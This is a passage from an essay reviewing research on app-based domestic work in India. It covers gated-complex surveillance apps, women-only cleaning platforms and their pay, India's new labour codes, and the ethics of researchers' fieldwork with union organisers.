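The study's account of surveillance mostly concerns platforms that find people work. In the India chapter of *The Formalization of Social Precarities*, a report for Data & Society (Tandon, Rathi and colleagues, 2024), Tandon and Rathi study apps such as MyGate, which control who enters gated housing complexes. Workers encounter these apps regardless of how they found their jobs. Between March and May 2023, Tandon and Rathi visited four complexes in Delhi and spoke with six guards, seven platform and domestic workers, and three members of residents' associations.

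At one complex, domestic workers entered with a passcode, and the app recorded their entries and exits in an attendance register that every household could see. Residents could rate and review workers, and list the items or cash a worker was carrying out. Guards held anyone whose belongings were not on the list. The researchers found no way for workers to see their own records. Urban Company, which supplies workers, later invested ₹500 million in MyGate, which monitors them.

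A domestic worker who finds jobs through her neighbours instead of Urban Company still has to pass through the gate. This is an important addition to the 2021 findings. The evidence on caste is weaker than in the earlier study because Tandon and Rathi, who state that they belong to dominant castes, considered the subject too sensitive to ask workers about directly. Instead, they used existing research on caste to interpret workers' stories.

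Ashrit, a delivery worker, said he didn't much mind the identity checks, only the delay when customers forgot to approve his entry. Tandon and Rathi read his indifference as resignation, because he could not refuse the checks and keep his job. They may be right, but he may simply care more about lost time than privacy. A standpoint theorist needs a reason to prefer her own explanation to the worker's, and Tandon and Rathi's reason comes from theory.

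### What still holds in 2026

The study's most outdated finding is that men do the on-demand cleaning. In BehanBox's *The App Fixes the Hour* (2026), the doctoral researcher Hitesh Potdar describes 2024 as a turning point, when investors began to fund services that send a cleaner within 10 to 15 minutes. Companies recruited women directly in slums and tenements, and later through workers' relatives and neighbours. The Week's *Tech vs living wages* (2026) describes Snabbit, one of the largest of these services, as an all-women platform. By July 2026 it had 20,000 registered workers doing about 60,000 jobs a day in 10 cities, according to Eastern Eye's *Tech startups reshape India's domestic work sector with app bookings*.

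These services sell everyday sweeping and dishwashing, so men may still dominate deep cleaning. But the new workers also need smartphones and have to travel between homes, so the barriers that Rathi and Tandon emphasised could be overcome. Companies' hiring decisions probably mattered more than the 2021 report suggests.

The danger the Delhi manager cited for excluding women is real. Pronto, a rival service, teaches recruits to send an SOS from a client's home, according to Reuters' *India's home-help services see surge in orders but come with risks* (2026). In ThePrint's *Molested by customers, women gig workers say they work in fear*, women in Delhi and Bengaluru said that they have few safeguards and that fear of losing work stops many from reporting harassment.

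Later interviews support the findings on control. Potdar's interviewees describe ratings that depend on smiling as much as on cleaning, and customers who fill the booked time with extra tasks. On some platforms, a worker's rating affects how much health insurance she gets. In *Why gig workers can't choose working hours even in extreme weather* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), an Urban Company worker in Faridabad says she doesn't feel like a "partner" either. She used to choose whether to accept a booking, but the app now assigns bookings automatically. If she cancels more than four in 28 days, the company may send her for retraining or suspend her.

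Pay is still the strongest argument for the platforms. Eastern Eye reports that one Snabbit worker earns about ₹45,000 a month, roughly three times typical informal earnings. Shanti, whom Potdar interviewed in Mumbai, earns about ₹1,000 a day, and within months she had repaid a debt and brought her children to the city. But she works shifts of nearly 12 hours, so she earns roughly ₹85 an hour, and she has lost weight and has constant joint pain. A worker in The Core's *Inside the other ten minute economy* likes her app because the pay is good and customers can't speak rudely to her.

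Not every worker gains from the platforms. In *Domestic workers, unions raise alarm over 'Insta Help' apps*, Kumari (2025) interviewed a Delhi woman who already made ₹20,000–25,000 a month from five households she knew. Urban Company's instant service, InstaHelp, drew women from stable jobs with a promise of ₹25,000, and several found the new work more precarious, according to BOOM's *The Rs 25,000 promise that pulled women workers to InstaHelp*. The Week doubts that companies can sustain current wages while charging customers so little to win the market.

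Workers are less isolated than they were in 2019, when most platform workers in the study knew no one else on their platform and the Delhi unions the team approached had not heard of such companies. By April 2025, Delhi unions were campaigning against InstaHelp. In 2026, Snabbit cleaners in Greater Noida, near Delhi, went on strike after an alleged assault on a colleague (NDTV, 2026).

The law has also changed, though less than the researchers wanted. In November 2025 the government replaced 29 labour laws with four codes. The Code on Social Security recognises gig workers, but how the government will implement it is unclear, and the code on occupational safety doesn't mention them, as Krishnamurthy explains. According to Krishnamurthy, in *Invisible and Unprotected*, the codes include domestic workers as wage workers but protect them poorly, so a union president slightly overstated the problem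 in telling Michigan Public (2026) that the codes don't mention them. The protection is poor partly because, as India Development Review's *Counted, yet excluded* explains, the codes don't recognise homes as workplaces. A woman who cleans through an app therefore lacks safety protections both as a gig worker and as someone who works in a home. In January 2026, ten unions unsuccessfully petitioned the Supreme Court to have domestic workers recognised and their needs addressed in the new laws.

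## What the researchers learned about power in fieldwork

Most of the domestic work study's findings about workers came from one-off interviews. In her 2018 review, Tandon had warned that interviewers have the final say over how people's accounts are presented, because they interpret and publish them. To reduce this power, she suggests that researchers meet people somewhere familiar, let them ask about the interviewer's life or the project, and return the results in a form their community can use. She also suggests testing a questionnaire on the community first, so that researchers can find out which of their assumptions are wrong.

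She also records objections to this style of research. Daphne Patai argues that reflexive researchers can create a false intimacy, which hides the difference in power and primes people to talk. Judith Stacey thinks that ideals such as authenticity and reciprocity build a "delusion of alliance" that ends in betrayal, because she sees social research as inherently exploitative. Other critics say that researchers state their privilege and then carry on as before. These objections are hard to satisfy together, because a researcher who gets closer to workers to show that her reflexivity is more than a statement also increases the risks that Patai and Stacey describe.

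### Rapport and silence

Tandon and Rathi report in *Doing Standpoint Theory* that workers and unions kept asking them why they should take part. In the workers' experience, researchers presented themselves as allies, collected what they needed, and were gone when the community later wanted help, because the time or money had run out. Often the researchers never shared their findings with the community. From these experiences, workers had independently reached a conclusion similar to Stacey's.

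Tandon and Rathi found it easier to build rapport with company representatives than with workers, because the researchers spoke English more fluently than colloquial Hindi and company staff already knew what research was. Many workers didn't, and they distrusted the researchers until the two explained the politics of the project. This is awkward for a study meant to start from workers' experience, since the researchers got on most easily with people whose accounts they intended to challenge. Even so, conversations with larger companies and officials stayed formal, while workers, unions and a few small, socially minded companies often found the interviews cathartic and expected some benefit in return.

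Some interviewees brought up caste hierarchy to justify or complain about particular tasks. Tandon and Rathi often hesitated to respond to political statements, and say they were at times "complicit through our silence". They wanted to keep the interview on its subject, and perhaps also to protect rapport so people would reveal their real views. The second reason is odd coming from researchers who reject the idea of a neutral interviewer. Silence was probably better for the data, since workers may stop saying what they think if the interviewer corrects them. But a worker may leave believing the researcher agrees with her, which is close to Patai's false intimacy.

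There was also a practical limit to what the researchers could offer workers in return. Workers asked whether another platform would be better for them, and the researchers often couldn't say, because they were still trying to find out.

In their essay, Tandon and Rathi conclude that feminist research may never be fully non-extractive. Researchers put on some of their friendliness, work to a budget, and decide what the interviews mean. Better funding and interviewers who speak the workers' language would help with some of this, but someone would still have to interpret the answers. Mewa (2020) writes in *Platformisation of Domestic Work in India* that the team also came to see that workers might find its questions as invasive as those of recruiters. Yet in the 2021 report, Rathi and Tandon describe their principles as "non-extractive" throughout the project, which is harder to believe than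 the essay's more modest claim.

### Finding workers

Domestic workers are scattered across private homes, so Rathi and Tandon looked for platform workers through unions, referrals, and the platforms themselves, and by paying for services as customers.

Reaching workers through unions worked only in Bengaluru, where DWRU asked its members how they had found their jobs. Sumathi, one of its organisers, could hardly believe that members of her own union were getting work online. This approach favours workers who already have someone to defend them. First-generation migrants are less likely to belong to a union and more vulnerable to exploitation, so researchers who rely on union networks may miss some of the worst cases.

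Referrals from one worker to another produced little, because most platform workers didn't know any others. Rathi and Tandon report no particular ethical problem with the referrals.

Asking platforms for introductions worked better than the team expected, but only two of the companies that shared workers' details got the workers' consent first. The team therefore told every worker about the study's aims and outputs and let her opt out at any point, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Platforms, Power, and Politics*. Workers could then refuse the interview, but the company had already shared their details. Refusing could also be harder because the person making the introduction was often the worker's manager.

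Parijatha G.P., another DWRU organiser, describes in GenderIT how a company could control an interview. A representative of CrewOnJobs, a platform for cleaners, sat in while she interviewed a worker called Kavitha. Parijatha asked few questions about the company and avoided criticising it openly. Kavitha still spoke about harassment at work, and the representative promised to help and blacklisted the employer. His presence may therefore have discouraged complaints about the company more than about customers. He refused to let Parijatha meet workers alone, but she contacted them through people the union knew in the area. They told her about unpaid wages, sexual harassment and false accusations of theft, and she believed they spoke freely only because he wasn't there. Contacting them without the company's permission seems justified here, since the workers' consent was what mattered.

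When platforms wouldn't take part, the team reached their workers as a paying customer. It bought subscriptions to marketplaces and placement agencies to get workers' contact details, and told the workers how it had got them. It also hired two workers from on-demand platforms for a one-time cleaning. The researchers asked them for an interview only after they had finished the job and been paid, so that they would feel no pressure to agree. Both said yes, and DWRU organisers arranged the interviews.

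Rathi and Tandon call their position as customers "disingenuous" and acknowledge that they were supporting the system they were studying. Waiting until after payment was a sensible precaution, but it may not have removed all the pressure. Customers also rate cleaners, and Rathi and Tandon don't say whether they had already rated these two. A cleaner who could lose her account over a low rating may not feel free to refuse a customer.

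### What the union organisers saw

In April 2020, GenderIT, a feminist technology site run by the Association for Progressive Communications, published accounts by the four organisers who had done the interviews in Bengaluru: Parijatha, Radha, Sumathi and Zeenathunnisa. In their introduction, Tandon and Rathi write that the four had no training in research and were taking part in a formal project for the first time. But Parijatha had previously posed as a worker to investigate placement agencies, and Zeenathunnisa had collected research data. Perhaps neither counted as formal research, but Tandon and Rathi could have given this experience more weight, since their project was about whose knowledge counts.

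The organisers' experience of rapport was the opposite of Tandon and Rathi's. Workers were more comfortable when Parijatha introduced herself as a unionist than as a researcher. Companies were less welcoming. Radha writes in GenderIT that many agencies refused to talk to her, were hostile to her union work or missed appointments. Zeenathunnisa waited for hours for a company representative to share workers' details, then went into the compound and got phone numbers from the workers themselves, which she compares to detective work. Tandon and Rathi's ease with companies therefore probably had more to do with who they were than with how open the companies were.

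Workers were distrustful even when their interviewers belonged to a union. Zeenathunnisa found most interviewees uncooperative, and thought they feared companies the way a criminal fears the police. When Parijatha phoned women registered with the marketplace Gharelu Help, only one in seven spoke to her.

According to the 2021 report, the team interviewed workers in familiar places, most often their homes. But Sumathi describes a worker called Manjula who agreed to meet her on a main road. The survey took 20 to 30 minutes, and Manjula had ten before her husband came to collect her. Passers-by upset Sumathi by asking what profit she was making from it. The review's advice about familiar places assumes that a worker has free time and somewhere private to talk.

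Radha's account shows most clearly what an experienced organiser could add. The Centre for Internet and Society credits her with suggesting that interviewers ask about everyday signs of caste discrimination, such as separate utensils or lifts, rather than directly about discrimination. Her own account is less favourable. She realised that the questionnaire was incomplete, and writes that "we should have asked every worker" about separate utensils and gloves, which implies that the team didn't. A trial of the questionnaire, as the review recommends, might have revealed the gap earlier.

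Some women heard a direct question about sexual harassment as an attack on their character, and replied that they went to work only to work. Radha had more success asking whether the employer was good, whether he was a man, and whether they had to go to him for their salary. As with the survey questions about rape, people found it easier to describe a situation than to accept a label for it.

She waited to ask sensitive questions until workers trusted her. Some who had hidden their caste from the platform told her what it was only late in the interview. This is skilled interviewing, but Patai could reasonably object that workers reveal more than they intended because the conversation feels like a friendship.

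One answer to Patai and Stacey is to keep helping participants after the interview. Seema, a cleaner and cook from Assam, feared that her former placement agencies would learn what she said. Tandon and Zeenathunnisa explained the study to Seema's daughter, who persuaded her to take part. Seema described wage theft and bonded labour, and said that an agency had taken her identity documents by force. The Centre for Internet and Society recounts that Zeenathunnisa stayed in touch and, with the union's support, helped her get new ones. The alliance was real mainly because the union would still be there after the project ended.

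Migrant women asked Parijatha, one of the organisers, how she would help them get benefits and why they should open up to her. She struggled to answer because she couldn't help them directly. Zeenathunnisa told one interviewee that the team was doing the research so that others wouldn't face the same problems. She was probably sincere, but no study can guarantee that outcome.

### How far participation went

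Tandon and Rathi named their partner as Stree Jagruti Samiti in 2019 and as the union DWRU in the 2021 report. The two organisations are separate but closely linked. Stree Jagruti Samiti is a women's organisation that supports the union, according to Common Cause's *Empowerment*. Geeta Menon co-founded Stree Jagruti Samiti and is joint secretary of DWRU, according to her openDemocracy profile, *Geeta Menon*.

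Rathi and Tandon say they involved the union from the outset, including in planning. This may be true of its leaders, but at least some of the interviewers joined later. Parijatha writes that the Centre for Internet and Society approached her in "August last year", presumably August 2019, two months after interviews began. Sumathi found the explanation of the project hard to follow and at first decided not to take it on. She was afraid she couldn't complete the ten surveys expected of each organiser, and agreed only after Menon and the other three did. She then signed a contract and received a recorder. From her account, she seems to have been accepting a difficult job more than helping to choose the research questions.

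Even so, the organisers changed what the project could learn. While looking for another company's office, Parijatha met a worker whose apartment building used the MyGate app. Through this worker, Parijatha interviewed migrant women who worked in such buildings. One said that guards had controlled access to jobs long before the app, and that the app had mainly increased employers' control over workers' movements. Parijatha published this three years before Tandon and Rathi visited gated complexes in Delhi to study the same kind of app.

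Participation also changed the mind of Radha, an organiser who began by thinking that all agencies were bad for workers. By the end, she thought that some platforms offered better pay and leave, and she no longer knew whether to recommend them to workers who asked her for jobs. She also considered starting an agency within the union. Her change of mind is an example of the political self-examination that the 2018 review left unexplained. She was willing to report an embarrassing detail about an activist's planned alternative agency, which would fight for social insurance for its workers but didn't provide it to its own staff.

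The organisers disagreed about platform workers' conditions. Radha said in a GenderIT account that these workers usually had higher salaries and better conditions, while Sumathi found that their conditions weren't very different from those of other domestic workers. Rathi and Tandon wrote the 2021 report, so they decided how to weigh these views. They list the organisers as the research team and acknowledge that their own authorship affected how workers' voices come across, but they don't give an example. The complaint about merely stating one's privilege seems strongest here, since readers would learn more from one passage that the organisers would have written differently.

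The GenderIT articles give the organisers more of a voice, though Tandon and Rathi edited them too. One of them summarised Zeenathunnisa's notes on each interview and warns that some of her insights may have been lost. Sumathi wrote in Kannada, and the editors published her original alongside a translation by Sumitra MB. The credits of the 2021 report list "Sumitra" instead of Sumathi, apparently a mix-up with her translator's name.

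### Returning the findings

Several workers had felt abandoned by earlier researchers, so the team planned a "feedback loop" to discuss the findings with workers and unions and turn them into something useful. The team presented early results at a meeting in Bengaluru in November 2019, with Menon translating into Kannada. According to Mewa, the researchers said that platform workers earned more on average, but a union member questioned how far workers actually received fair wages and benefits. An academic objected that ₹260 an hour, a figure one cleaner had given, was too much for a company to sustain. Workers and researchers pointed out that this figure left out unpaid time and travel costs.

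The 2021 report makes the weaker claim that wages matched or slightly exceeded those elsewhere. Rathi and Tandon don't say the meeting led to this change, but it is the kind of correction a feedback loop should produce.

The team also drafted a brochure for workers that explained the three types of platform and the risks and benefits of each. Union partners said it was written from a researcher's perspective, because workers cared less about types of platform than about how to benefit from them. The team began to redesign the brochure around workers' rights, and translated "platforms" as "online agencies" because workers already knew placement agencies. The team preferred images and audio notes to video because mobile data costs money. It also worried that a more useful brochure might encourage women to join platforms that would treat them badly.

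Some of this material went out through unions' networks, but the researchers don't say how many workers saw it or what they did with it. The project had a clearer practical use during the pandemic, when the team helped domestic workers' groups in Bengaluru document how many people had lost their jobs. The Centre for Internet and Society reports that the groups got the state government to commit to emergency support, but it doesn't say whether the money arrived.

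### What organisers asked of researchers in 2026

Tandon returned to these problems in CASTAC's *Platform Workers’ Organizing Diaries* (2026), which she co-authored with three other researchers and three organisers of gig workers. The organisers approved the text in Hindi, Kannada or Telugu before publication, and the researchers' network raised money to pay them for their time. These practices improve on the 2021 report, though it is much easier to share authorship of a blog post than of a report based on 65 interviews.

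Tandon interviewed Javed, a delivery worker and union member in Delhi. He wants researchers to collect data on how apps calculate earnings and incentives, explain it to riders, share their results and protect workers' identities. He also thinks unions should tell members that "our first identity is that we are workers", regardless of religion, caste or gender. This message is in tension with intersectionality, but it may be a good way to bring riders together. Tandon and her co-authors print it without comment, which seems right in an essay meant to convey organisers' views.

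Abdul Nayeem, an organiser in Hyderabad, argues that researchers should let workers' changing circumstances shape their research questions. He suggests studying whether drone deliveries will displace workers.

Researchers often write a union's press releases and make its posters, then leave when their project ends. Manju Goel, who has organised workers across more than 20 platforms, would like them to spend a few hours a week or month teaching organisers to do this work themselves, speak some English and use AI tools. She also says that unions are "clever at using researchers", which researchers who worry about extraction seldom mention. Many researchers can't say no, she says, and end up doing more work for the union than for their own project.

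Goel also asks researchers to support organisers financially, either by making small monthly payments for a fixed period or by including them in projects as collaborators. This would make the exchange fairer, but an organiser who depends on a project for income may find it harder to tell the researchers that their questions are wrong.
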